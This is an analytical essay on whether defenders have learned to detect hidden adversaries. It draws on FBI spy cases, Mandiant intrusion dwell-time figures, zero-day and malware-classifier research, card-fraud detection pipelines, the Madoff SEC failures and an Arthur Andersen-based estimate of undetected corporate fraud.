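| A way to track secret papers | The FBI preferred to control digital files, so an employee could still walk out with documents |

The FBI resisted the dedicated unit for several years. The Inspector General wanted the unit's staff to be free to look for patterns in failed operations without waiting for an accusation. That would have mattered in the 1980s, when the FBI set up a temporary team after each bad discovery and then disbanded it.

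Other delays had more ordinary causes. In 2003 the FBI declined to repair the computer system that Hanssen had searched, because it expected to replace the system soon. It abandoned the replacement in January 2005 and planned to finish another by the end of 2009. In March 2005, following new government-wide guidelines, it also stopped interviewing references and neighbours in routine background checks on existing staff unless something else had raised a concern. The change helped reduce a backlog, and the Inspector General had no reason to call the new standard unreasonable. But the standard works only if concerns are recorded, and nobody had documented Hanssen's many security breaches in his personnel or security file.

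The 2007 review mostly describes programmes, and their existence doesn't show that they caught spies. The FBI gave 4,721 security polygraphs in the four years to 2005. If one employee in 100,000 is a spy, even a perfect test would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding one. If the tests found no spies, the FBI could therefore conclude almost nothing about whether they worked.

### Leandro Aragoncillo

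Leandro Aragoncillo joined the FBI as an intelligence analyst in July 2004, after most of these reforms had begun. He had worked in the Vice President's office from 1999 to 2002. In both jobs he passed classified documents to current and former officials in the Philippines, where he was born.

Before hiring him, the FBI asked him in a polygraph test whether he had ever disclosed classified information to an unauthorised person. He said no, and the examiner found no sign of deception. A credit report showed heavy debts and a large recent repayment, but the specialist who reviewed it saw nothing relevant. The FBI also recorded that he was ineligible for the most restricted intelligence because two of his siblings were not American citizens. A few weeks after starting work, he stated on a form that he had no such relatives, and the FBI gave him access.

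In September 2004 he began searching the FBI's case system for material on the Philippines. On 5 November a colleague saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on his screen. She knew his group worked on terrorism, and she reported what she had seen to the security officer, saying that people had become more careful since Hanssen. The officer doubted that anyone would look up improper documents on a screen that faced the room. He walked past the desk a couple of times, saw nothing unusual, and never considered checking the computer's record of searches.

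Immigration agents accidentally gave the FBI a lead in March 2005, when they asked why Aragoncillo had shown his FBI identification and intervened on behalf of a former Philippine police official they had arrested for overstaying his visa. The FBI treated the matter as possible misconduct. The security officer had taken part in the call with the immigration agency, but he took three months to connect it with what the analyst had told him.

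When the FBI at last audited Aragoncillo's searches, it found that he had been looking up his own name, as Hanssen had. A second audit, on 8 July, showed that he had downloaded or printed 106 documents unrelated to his work in under three months. The FBI opened an espionage investigation five days later and arrested him in September. He received 10 years in prison.

The Aragoncillo case shows improvement in some respects but not others. An analyst had learned from Hanssen's arrest to report what she saw, and the offices involved worked together quickly once the audit was done. But in November a colleague had already given the FBI a reason to run the check that exposed Aragoncillo, and it could have done so then. The Inspector General concluded that the FBI should have found him significantly earlier.

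### Do spies last less long than they used to?

Aragoncillo's case alone can't show that spy-catching improved. An audit exposed him ten months after his first improper search at the FBI, compared with 21 years for Hanssen. But he had already passed secrets from the Vice President's office, and counting from his first day there, he may have gone undetected for as long as six years.

The best public collection of cases is Herbig's study for the Defense Department. A researcher could use it to compare how long known spies lasted in the early decades and in the later ones. If the later spies had shorter careers, better detection could explain it, but so could a change in the kind of people who get caught.

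Suppose that in one period a service catches 50 careless spies, who last a year each, and 50 careful ones, who last 20 years each. The average career of a caught spy is 10.5 years. In the next period it catches 150 careless spies and 50 careful ones, exactly as quickly as before. The average falls to just under 6 years, although the service is no better at catching spies. If the careful spies then learn to escape altogether, the average falls to one year, although the service is doing worse than in either earlier period.

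Recent spies have also had less time to be discovered. A study that ends in 2015 misses Manuel Rocha and anyone else caught later, so its most recent cases are mostly short ones. A researcher can correct for this by counting, in both periods, only spies caught within, say, ten years of starting. The comparison still leaves out spies who are never caught.

### What would settle the question

The strongest evidence would again be a foreign service's own list of its agents, this time covering periods before and after the reforms. Nobody outside that service is likely to see one for many years.

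How each investigation began is weaker evidence. If audits and financial checks work, they should sometimes raise the first suspicion. In the cases that came to light after Ames, the first useful lead often came from elsewhere, such as a Russian source for Hanssen and immigration agents for Aragoncillo. It would be encouraging if the FBI's own checks started a growing share of investigations, provided that the number of such cases also grew, since the share could rise just because fewer defectors were coming over.

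Agencies could also record which checks each captured spy passed while spying. In Aragoncillo's case the polygraph missed him, nobody followed up the grounds for suspicion in his credit report and questionnaire, and nobody read the computer's record. The polygraph's failure is a fault in the test, while the others are faults in how the checks were used, so they need different remedies. With a few dozen such histories an agency could estimate how often each check fails. Its estimates would probably be too favourable, because they would leave out spies who beat every check. The FBI could avoid that bias by testing its checks on trusted employees who imitate a spy's behaviour.

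Some of the numbers needed to judge whether spy-catching has improved may already exist. An agency that audits its computers can count how many alarms it investigates, how many are false and how long each takes to resolve. The FBI has classified what its monitoring can do, which is sensible, since Hanssen read the files on the hunt for him. But outsiders must therefore rely largely on the FBI and its inspectors to find out whether the bureau has learned.

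## Has defence against malware and intrusion improved?

Firms that investigate computer break-ins publish much more about their cases than the FBI does about its own. Mandiant's yearly reports give the median dwell time of intruders in the cases it has investigated, from 2011 onwards. This is the best long-running measure of how quickly defenders find intruders, and at first sight it shows a very large improvement.

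| Year of the cases | Median dwell time in days |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 |
| 2014 | 205 |
| 2015 | 146 |
| 2017 | 101 |
| 2018 | 78 |
| 2019 | 56 |
| 2020 | 24 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2022 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

The first figure comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends* report on 2011. The 2015 figure comes from Bruneau (2016), *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report*; the 2017 figure from Dark Reading's *Attacker Dwell Time Still Too Long, Research Shows*; the 2024 figure from Kutscher (2025), *M-Trends 2025*; and most of the others from SecurityWeek.

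Victims have also become better at noticing intruders themselves. In 2011, only 6 per cent did, and the rest heard from an outsider. In 2025, 52 per cent found the first evidence themselves. The share has fluctuated, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days* puts it at 59 per cent in 2020, and Mandiant at 43 per cent in 2024.

### Whose intrusions the median counts

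SecurityWeek cautions that these figures cover only Mandiant's own investigations, not all intrusions worldwide. They also leave out undiscovered intruders. The mix of cases has changed too. In 2011 Mandiant worked mainly on criminal and economic espionage, but ransomware later became a large part of its work. A ransomware crew reveals itself when it demands money, which ends its dwell time.

*Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* (Urgent Communications, 2021) reports that ransomware rose from 14 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2019 to 25 per cent in 2020. The median dwell time in 2020 was 5 days for ransomware cases, 45 days for other cases and 24 days overall. SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant called the surge in ransomware a "major factor" in that year's fall in median dwell time.

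Ransomware can't explain the whole trend, however. Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises* reports that the median time to discovery in other cases fell from 45 days in 2020 to 36 in 2021. By 2025 ransomware was down to 13 per cent of cases, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, yet the overall median was only 14 days. The median was about 9 days when the victim found the intruder and 25 when an outsider did. These two groups cover all the cases that the attacker did not announce, so the median for those cases must lie between 9 and 25 days. Fewer than one in ten of them involved ransomware. Defenders therefore do seem to find ordinary intruders sooner than they did in 2020, at least among Mandiant's clients.

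Intruders' stays may have shortened partly because intruders now work faster, and so may trigger the same defences sooner. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, and the median time before they do so fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A shorter stay also does not necessarily mean less damage. Mandiant (2022) reported a median stay of 21 days but noted that a determined attacker needs only a few.

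### Intruders who stay

The median dwell time rose in 2024 and again in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise largely to cyber spies and North Korean IT workers, both of whom try to stay for a long time. The IT workers use false identities to get hired as remote employees and earn money for their government. The median dwell time was 122 days for each group, and some of the North Koreans lasted more than a year.

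The 122 days for espionage are a fairer comparison with the 416 days of 2011 than the overall 14 is, because so many of Mandiant's cases in 2011 involved espionage. Defenders seem to have improved against spies too, but by much less than the headline series implies. The 416 and 122 figures both leave out spies who were still undiscovered at the end of the year, and nobody can know whether that group has shrunk.

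Defenders can still take more than a year to detect an intruder. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes an espionage campaign against American law firms, technology companies and others, which Mandiant began investigating in March 2025 and which Google attributes to groups probably linked to China. The intruders used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder return at will), and remained undetected for an average of 393 days. This figure isn't directly comparable with the medians, because a few very long stays can raise an average.

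The intruders put BRICKSTORM on equipment that cannot run ordinary security software, such as the devices at the edge of a network and the systems that manage a company's virtual servers (whole computers simulated in software). Firms often forget they own such equipment and don't monitor it. In at least two cases the intruders wanted files from a well-protected virtual server, so they copied the server and read the files from the copy. They never switched the copy on, so its security software never ran.

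At one victim, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the company had begun its investigation. This copy was set to wait until a date months later before contacting its operators. Investigators who cleaned the network and then watched its traffic for a few weeks would have seen nothing suspicious, and could easily have decided that their clean-up had worked.

Most victims also never learned how the intruders had got in. Many firms keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so the record of the break-in was gone long before anyone looked for it. Such a firm knows that its defences failed but can't tell which one to fix, as the CIA couldn't after 1985. Mandiant recommends keeping logs for longer, but that helps only with the next intrusion.

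### How one victim's loss protects the others

Defenders of computers can learn from one another in ways that mole hunters mostly cannot. When a firm finds new malware, it can send a sample to a security company, whose analysts extract a signature and distribute it to all their customers. When attackers use a flaw in a program, its maker can issue a patch that protects everyone who installs it, including people who haven't been attacked yet. Investigators publish detailed accounts of intrusions, as Yoder and colleagues did, so that other firms can look for the same signs. The large number of attackers also helps, since one careless crew can give away a trick that hundreds of others use.

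By 2011, many intruders were already avoiding signature-based detection by using little malware. Mandiant found malware on only 54 per cent of the machines that intruders had got into, and in every case that year the intruders used valid passwords. Many firms now install software that monitors behaviour on each machine. It might raise an alarm if a word processor starts reading stored passwords, even if every program involved is legitimate.

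Attackers' changes of tactics are some evidence that this learning works. Cobalt Strike BEACON, a program for testing defences that criminals adopted for real attacks, fell from more than a quarter of the malware that Mandiant saw in 2021 to 2 per cent in 2025, probably in part because defenders had become good at recognising it. Email phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into letting attackers in, fell from 14 per cent of intrusions in 2024 to 6 per cent in 2025 as automatic filters improved, while fraudulent telephone calls rose to 11 per cent. Filters can't stop an employee from believing a plausible caller, so defenders have had to start learning again how to prevent these intrusions.

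The people behind BRICKSTORM seem to have understood how defenders share information. In the cases Mandiant studied, they never used the same sample twice, or the same internet domain for controlling it at two victims. A list of one victim's suspicious files and addresses was therefore useless to the next victim. This slowed the defenders down, but Mandiant's analysts wrote broader rules that match features shared by many versions of the program, and several companies found BRICKSTORM by running such rules over their old backups. American and Canadian agencies published their own report, CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), and added signatures for three more samples in December 2025.

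### Attacks that came to light years later

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that attackers can use before the maker knows of it or has a fix. Attacks that use one are hard to spot at the time, but researchers have sometimes been able to look for them later.

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras looked for attacks that had exploited software flaws before the flaws became public. They had records from about 11 million computers running Symantec's security products, showing which files had appeared on each machine and when. They took malicious files known to exploit publicly disclosed flaws and searched the records for appearances of those files before disclosure. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with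 a median of about 8 months.

Bilge and Dumitras found that the number of attacks on a flaw rose after its disclosure, in some cases by a factor of up to 100,000. A patch protects only the people who install it, and any attacker can learn from its release where to look for the flaw. Disclosure can therefore lead from covert attacks on a few chosen victims to conspicuous attacks on anyone who is slow to update.

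*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of flaws their owners have kept secret. On average, a flaw remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years after its first discovery. A quarter stayed secret for less than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. Someone who held 100 such flaws could expect outsiders to find about 6 of them in a year. The collection may have been unusual, but it suggests that the 8 months found by Bilge and Dumitras is too short for flaws that their owners use sparingly. Bilge and Dumitras could only find attacks on flaws that had since become public.

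Both studies are old now, and the more recent figures are mostly counts. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google tracked 100 zero-days in use by attackers in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Like the number of arrested spies, this count rises when attackers do more and also when defenders look harder. Google says its figures cover only what it has tracked and may change as past incidents come to light (Tarre, 2026, *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks*). SecurityWeek adds that investigators have attributed fewer than half of the 2025 zero-days to anybody.

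Criminals reveal some of these flaws by trying to make money from them. In 2025 a group using the name CL0P exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software. According to TechInformed, exploitation began by 9 August, with suspicious activity as early as 10 July. In September the group emailed Oracle's customers, saying it had their documents and demanding payment. A spy exploiting the same flaw would have had no reason to send the email, and customers might have gone on using the faulty software for years.

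Attackers have also become faster at exploiting flaws. According to Google, the first known attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025. A defender who installs every patch on the day it appears is therefore still too late to prevent many attacks.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports some improvement. Among flaws known to have been exploited, the share exploited on or before the day the flaw was published fell from 28.93 per cent in 2025 to 23.43 per cent in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck sells information about such flaws, so it has no obvious motive to play the problem down. But the 2026 figure is less complete, because researchers may still discover early attacks on flaws published this spring, as Bilge and Dumitras did for the flaws they studied.

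### Detectors that go out of date

Many security products now use classifiers, programs that learn from thousands of labelled examples to tell malicious files from harmless ones. Researchers had published scores of up to 0.99 out of 1 for classifiers of Android apps, which made the problem look nearly solved.

*TESSERACT*, a 2019 study by Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues, argued that such scores were often inflated. Many researchers had mixed apps from different years and split them at random into training and test sets, so a classifier could be trained on an app from 2016 and tested on one from 2014. In use, a classifier cannot be trained on malware that does not exist yet. Pendlebury and colleagues also found that many tests contained an unrealistically high proportion of malware, which makes a classifier's alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. They retested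 three classifiers on 129,000 apps from a three-year period, keeping the apps in date order and the proportions realistic, and confirmed that the published results were inflated.

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner measured how a malware classifier's performance declines over time. They trained the classifier on a year's worth of apps. Its score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of new apps. Attackers did not cause all of this decline, since harmless apps also change and begin to look unfamiliar.

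Chen and colleagues' remedy is to have analysts regularly examine the few new apps the classifier is least sure about, then retrain it on their answers. When analysts examined the same number of apps, this method missed 9 per cent of malware, compared with 14 per cent for the best earlier method. The classifier stays useful because analysts keep giving it up-to-date answers.

The remedy misses malware that the classifier confidently labels harmless, because analysts examine only the doubtful apps. A malware author who imitates harmless apps very well could therefore escape both the classifier and the analysts until a victim complains.

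### Does old code get safer?

Defenders can also improve by removing the flaws that intruders rely on. A flaw in a program, like a crack in a wing and unlike a spy, does not try to evade detection, so trial and error should work here if it works anywhere in computer security.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's 2006 study *Milk or Wine* tested whether software security improves or worsens with age. It covered seven and a half years and 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. Code already present at the start of the study accounted for 62 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities. Reports of flaws in this old code became significantly less frequent over time, so OpenBSD did improve, but slowly. The median flaw in the old code took at least 2.6 years to be reported. People might also have reported fewer flaws because they were looking less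 hard.

Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues studied several large open-source projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022). They found that the average vulnerability had been in the code for about four years when it was fixed. The average was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The flaws that developers fix are getting older, but partly because the code itself is. Vulnerable code still disappears sooner than ordinary code, as one would expect if the people searching for flaws are making progress.

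The developers of these programs have therefore learned, though over years rather than weeks. Each new version adds code with new flaws, and an intruder needs only one that nobody else has found.

### Which opponents defenders have learned to beat

Defenders have improved most against ordinary criminals, who attack many victims, reuse their tools and are usually found within weeks. These criminals adapt, but their changes show up in the next victim's network, so defenders get feedback while it is still useful.

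Progress against ransomware is harder to judge. Defenders get plenty of feedback, because victims always find out about a successful attack, but it comes after the damage, and its speed is a poor measure of their skill. The share of attacks that defenders stop before the files are locked would be a better measure than dwell time. A steady fall in the share of cases in which the victim first hears of the attack from the attacker, which was 44 per cent in 2025, would also be a good sign.

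The evidence on defence against patient spies is mixed. A median of 122 days looks much better than 416, but BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for more than a year on average, and the total number of such intrusions is unknown. Security Affairs' *BRICKSTORM backdoor exposed* describes one victim where the intruders had access from April 2024 until at least 3 September 2025. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports Google's warning that companies may keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two years, so the figures for 2025 are certainly incomplete.

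Computer investigators have an advantage over mole hunters because backups preserve earlier states of a system. In several cases the intruders had already deleted BRICKSTORM, and investigators found it only in old backups. Backups therefore make it possible to estimate a detection rate. Suppose that investigators publish a rule for recognising a new backdoor, and 50 companies run it over their backups and discover that they once had the backdoor. If 10 of them had already caught the intruder without the rule, the detection rate for that campaign was 20 per cent. A rate of 40 per cent for a similar campaign three years later would be much better evidence of progress against quiet intruders than a fall in dwell time.

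The estimate would still be too high if the backdoor had versions that the rule didn't match, or if the victims who noticed nothing were also the ones who kept no backups. Firms would have to keep logs and backups for years and disclose intrusions that they could have kept secret. Attacks staged by a firm's own testers would help fill the gaps, since the firm knows when those began. Security companies could also publish the dwell time of spies separately every year, grouped by the year each intrusion began, and revise the old figures as new cases are discovered. The median for 2011 would then probably be higher than 416 days, because it would include intruders whom nobody had found when Mandiant calculated that figure.

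## Does fast feedback solve the problem in fraud detection?

Unlike mole hunters, banks that issue payment cards get help from millions of cardholders, many of whom check their statements and report purchases they never made. A bank therefore usually learns within weeks about a fraud it missed. It loses little money on most of these frauds, and it has many to learn from. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied more than 75 million online card payments made over three years, of which about 0.2 per cent, or roughly 150,000, were fraudulent. Herbig's study of American spies covers 209 people over nearly 70 years.

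### From payment to retraining

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a system modelled on one that their industrial partner uses every day. When a customer pays, the system checks details such as the PIN and the available balance. It then uses simple rules to refuse payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. These steps must be very quick because the customer is waiting.

The bank approves the payments that pass and then compares each with the cardholder's usual spending. Investigators write rules that score suspicious patterns. A payment might score 0.95 out of 1 if the same card was used on another continent less than an hour before. These rules catch only tricks that investigators already know, so a classifier trained on past payments also estimates how likely each new one is to be fraudulent.

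Investigators then phone the owners of the cards with the riskiest payments and ask whether they made those payments. If a cardholder says no, the investigators block the card and check its other recent payments. Their findings become new training examples, and engineers usually retrain the classifier at the end of the day. The bank learns of other frauds when cardholders dispute a payment. If nobody has disputed a payment after a set time, such as a month, the bank assumes that it was genuine and uses it for training too.

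A bank can therefore come close to calculating its detection rate. In an example from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators check 100 cards in a day and find that 40 have been used fraudulently. The bank later learns that there were 50 such cards that day, so its investigators caught 80 per cent of them. The FBI never learns how many spies there were to catch. The bank's figure is still slightly too high because it leaves out fraud that cardholders overlooked.

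### Late answers and selective checks

The bank first learns whether the payments it already suspected were fraudulent, and waits days or weeks to learn about the rest. Meanwhile, fraudsters invent new methods and honest customers change their habits, for example by spending more at holidays. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues complain that most studies of fraud detection ignore this delay and assume that the bank promptly learns whether each payment was fraudulent.

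The quick answers are also unrepresentative. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and its investigators can check 100. Even if all 100 turn out to be frauds, the bank won't find out about the other 1,900 until cardholders complain. Investigators won't call about payments that use a new trick the classifier scores as safe. A classifier trained only on the investigators' answers would be good at ranking suspicious payments but might be poor at judging ordinary ones.

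Dal Pozzolo and colleagues propose training two classifiers, one on the investigators' recent answers and the other on the older but more complete records, and averaging their scores. If they trained one classifier on everything, the old records would outweigh the few recent answers. They report that the method worked well on real payments. They also tried a standard correction for unrepresentative samples, which gives more weight to the examples that most resemble ordinary cases, and found it didn't help.

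Investigators could instead phone the owners of some unsuspicious cards just to learn from them. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) examines this trade-off between catching fraud now and learning to catch it later. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think investigators would ignore such requests, because each of these calls leaves a riskier payment unchecked. The investigators would probably be right. If 40 of every 100 calls about suspicious cards find a fraud, moving 10 of those calls a day to payments picked at random would miss about 4 frauds a day and find about one every 50 days. Cardholders also already check ordinary payments for free.

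Cardholders don't have to be very attentive for their complaints to be useful. Suppose a fraudster takes €3 from each of 100,000 cards and 70 per cent of the owners don't notice. The bank wrongly records 70,000 of the payments as genuine, but the other 30 per cent lead to complaints, 150 times the usual rate of 0.2 per cent. A classifier trained on these records would learn to treat such payments as highly suspicious. If only one owner in 1,000 noticed, the complaint rate would be 0.1 per cent, half the usual rate, and the classifier would learn that these payments were safer than average. So the fraudster needs a kind of payment that almost nobody questions.

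### Where the fraud went

The European Central Bank (ECB) puts fraud on cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at €1.3 billion in 2024, or 3.3 cents for every €100 spent. For payments of all kinds, the *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), published with the European Banking Authority (EBA), gives a rate of about 0.2 cents per €100. These figures imply that cards accounted for only about 2 per cent of the money but 31 per cent of the fraud.

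These rates are low enough for banks to tolerate, but they don't show that banks are getting better at stopping fraud. The joint figures cover only 2022 to 2024, and The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses* gives totals of €3.4 billion, €3.5 billion and €4.2 billion for those years. A rate rounded to 0.002 per cent could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025 per cent, so the rate that the European Banking Authority calls stable could have risen or fallen considerably.

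Fraudsters have changed their methods as banks have improved their defences. Criminals used to copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card and use it in shops. Card issuers responded by adding chips, which produce a new code for each purchase, so the data from one purchase can't be used to make another. But a chip gives no protection when somebody types a stolen card number into a website. In 2024 Europeans made most of their card payments in person, yet most card fraud took place remotely. We would expect this if chips had moved fraud out of shops, but we can't tell from one year's figures how much online fraud was displaced from shops and how much came with the growth of online shopping.

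European law now requires strong customer authentication for many online payments, which means customers must prove their identity in two different ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require this. The recipients may differ in other ways too, so authentication may not explain the whole gap, but it very likely explains some of it.

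Fraudsters have responded by persuading customers to authenticate the payments themselves. A caller might claim to be from the bank and tell a customer to move her savings to a "safe" account. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*, fraud by bank transfer rose 24 per cent in 2024 to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose 4 per cent. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) reports that manipulation of the payer made up more than half of the value of fraudulent transfers, a share that had risen sharply since 2023.

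Manipulation weakens the feedback that banks rely on. If a fraudster has convinced a customer that a payment will protect her savings, she will tell the bank's investigator that it is genuine. A phone call that would settle an ordinary case of card fraud therefore misleads the bank. The customer will probably discover the truth eventually, but it may take weeks or months. Her bank also has less reason to learn from her complaint, because customers bore 85 per cent of the losses from fraudulent transfers.

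### Madoff's satisfied clients

Bernard Madoff was a respected Wall Street figure who also managed other people's money. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint against him, he told two senior employees that this business was a Ponzi scheme. They understood him to mean that he had for years paid returns to some investors with money from others (SEC (2008)).

Clients of a Ponzi scheme can't easily tell that anything is wrong. Suppose a fund has told its clients that they own $1 billion between them but has only $300 million. As long as new deposits cover withdrawals, everyone who asks for money gets it. If clients ask for a third of their money at once, the fund can't pay, and they all find out at the same time. According to City AM's *On this day*, Madoff's investors needed their cash in late 2008, after two large investment banks had collapsed. He confessed on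 10 December and estimated the losses at $50 billion or more, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Investment Adviser and Former Chairman of NASDAQ Stock Market Arrested* (2008).

Although Madoff's clients had no reason to complain, other people did. Kotz (2009), the SEC's Inspector General, told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that the SEC had received six substantial complaints since 1992. The 2005 version of one was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs. Another was a set of e-mails in which an investment firm's own staff worked out that Madoff could not be trading as he claimed. The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations but never confirmed his trades with an independent third party.

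| Inquiry | Independent evidence within reach | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Records of the Depository Trust Company, which keeps track of who holds which securities | Got the company's records from Madoff instead of from the company |
| 2004–05, one office | Trading data from the NASD, the brokers' own regulator | Drafted a request but never sent it, because the data would take too long to review |
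| 2004–05, another office | Records of the institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account showed no activity, and did not follow it up |
| From 2006 | NASD data on the options he claimed to hold | Learned that he held none on the date in question, and took no further steps |

Neither office knew the other was also examining Madoff until he told one of them. Both concentrated on whether he was trading ahead of his customers' orders, a different offence. They caught him in contradictions and then accepted his explanations. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that any improper connection with Madoff or his family had influenced the staff's work.

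The SEC did get feedback, but it was harder to use than a cardholder's. A cardholder who says he never bought a television is reporting something he knows. The analysts who wrote to the SEC were arguing from public information that Madoff's results were impossible, and somebody at the SEC had to understand the argument and check it.

The failed examinations also helped Madoff raise money and may have prolonged the fraud. He told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured them.

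Kotz's office was considering recommendations that the SEC check a sample of trades with independent parties whenever somebody makes a specific allegation of fraud, and that it record why it did or didn't act on each complaint. After a fraud came to light, the SEC could use these records to see which of its reasons for dismissing complaints had been bad. But it would still have to find out about the fraud, and in Madoff's case that took a confession, 16 years after the first complaint.

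### What the fall of Arthur Andersen exposed

Madoff's case doesn't show how many other frauds regulators miss, but Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to estimate this for large American companies. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms, audited about a fifth of them. It also audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001. Andersen collapsed too, and all its clients had to find new auditors, who had a strong reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists also looked for scandals among Andersen's former clients, as did short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls.

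Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to fall, so its clients could not have improved their behavior in anticipation.

The share of companies caught committing fraud is the share that commit it multiplied by the chance that a fraud is caught. If former Andersen clients committed fraud as often as other companies, dividing the share of other companies caught by the share of former Andersen clients caught gives the ratio of the two groups' detection rates. If we also assume that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, that ratio is the normal detection rate. For example, if 2 per cent of other companies and 6 per cent of former Andersen clients are caught, the normal detection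 rate is one third.

Dyck and colleagues did this for four kinds of misconduct. Their published ratios and totals imply the numbers of cases below.

| What came to light | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 | 14 | 29 per cent |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 51 | 117 | 34 per cent |
| Shareholder lawsuits for securities fraud | 15 | 48 | 47 per cent |
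| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 | 46 | 52 per cent |

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that 33 per cent of fraud comes to light, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. The estimate combines the two kinds of misconduct at the top of the table, which new auditors were best placed to find. Each year, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were involved in securities fraud that later came to light, so the researchers conclude that about 10 per cent commit it.

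The true detection rate is probably lower, because the extra scrutiny is unlikely to have exposed every fraud. If it exposed 80 per cent of the frauds at former Andersen clients, for instance, the normal detection rate would be about 26 per cent.

One objection is that Andersen may have attracted dishonest clients. Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies in 1998–2000 on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting. Andersen's clients looked worse only on corrections to their accounts, which 16 per cent had to make, against 14 per cent of other companies, a difference that could be due to chance. They also repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference. This second test is weaker for shareholder lawsuits, where the ratio was 0.63 instead of the 1 expected if the groups were alike. With only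 53 cases, it can't rule out a real difference.

It is harder to rule out that nervous new auditors may have insisted on correcting borderline accounts that another auditor would have accepted. Some of the extra cases would then reflect caution rather than hidden fraud, and the normal detection rate would be higher than 33 per cent. The numbers are also small, and one more or one fewer case among the seven frauds that auditors exposed would change that detection rate to 26 or 34 per cent. Most of the cases are allegations, which companies usually settle before any court decides whether they meant to deceive. But even at the highest rate in the table, almost half of the misconduct would stay hidden.

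Andersen's fall accidentally served roughly the same purpose as random tax audits. Nobody can repeat it, so it can't show whether detection has improved since.

### Who notices

Shareholders lose money when a company's managers falsify its accounts, but they seldom expose the fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection depended on employees, journalists and industry regulators rather than on investors, the SEC or auditors. People were more likely to speak up if they had access to inside information or stood to receive a reward.

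Employees can see what the company actually does, whereas shareholders mostly see the accounts that the managers give them. Madoff's clients also relied on him to tell them how their investments were doing. A cardholder can spot a thief's purchase because the statement comes from the bank, and the thief can't remove the purchase from it. The cardholder also remembers what he bought and wants his money back. Where victims can detect a fraud and have a reason to report it, banks learn quickly enough to keep fraud to a few cents in every €100. A customer who has been talked into making a transfer also has an accurate statement, but she will see nothing wrong with it until she realises that the caller lied to her.

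## Many independent opponents or one coordinated opponent?

Banks also learn quickly because they have many opponents. Thousands of fraudsters steal card details and most have never met, so one careless thief can show a bank how a trick works while others are still using it. A mole hunter, by contrast, may face a single foreign service that plans the work of all its spies.

Suppose 100 opponents act independently, each with a 2 per cent chance of exposure in any month. The chance that all 100 escape notice for a month is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, so the defender has about an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one. A defender facing a single opponent with the same 2 per cent chance waits 50 months on average for the first detection to learn from.

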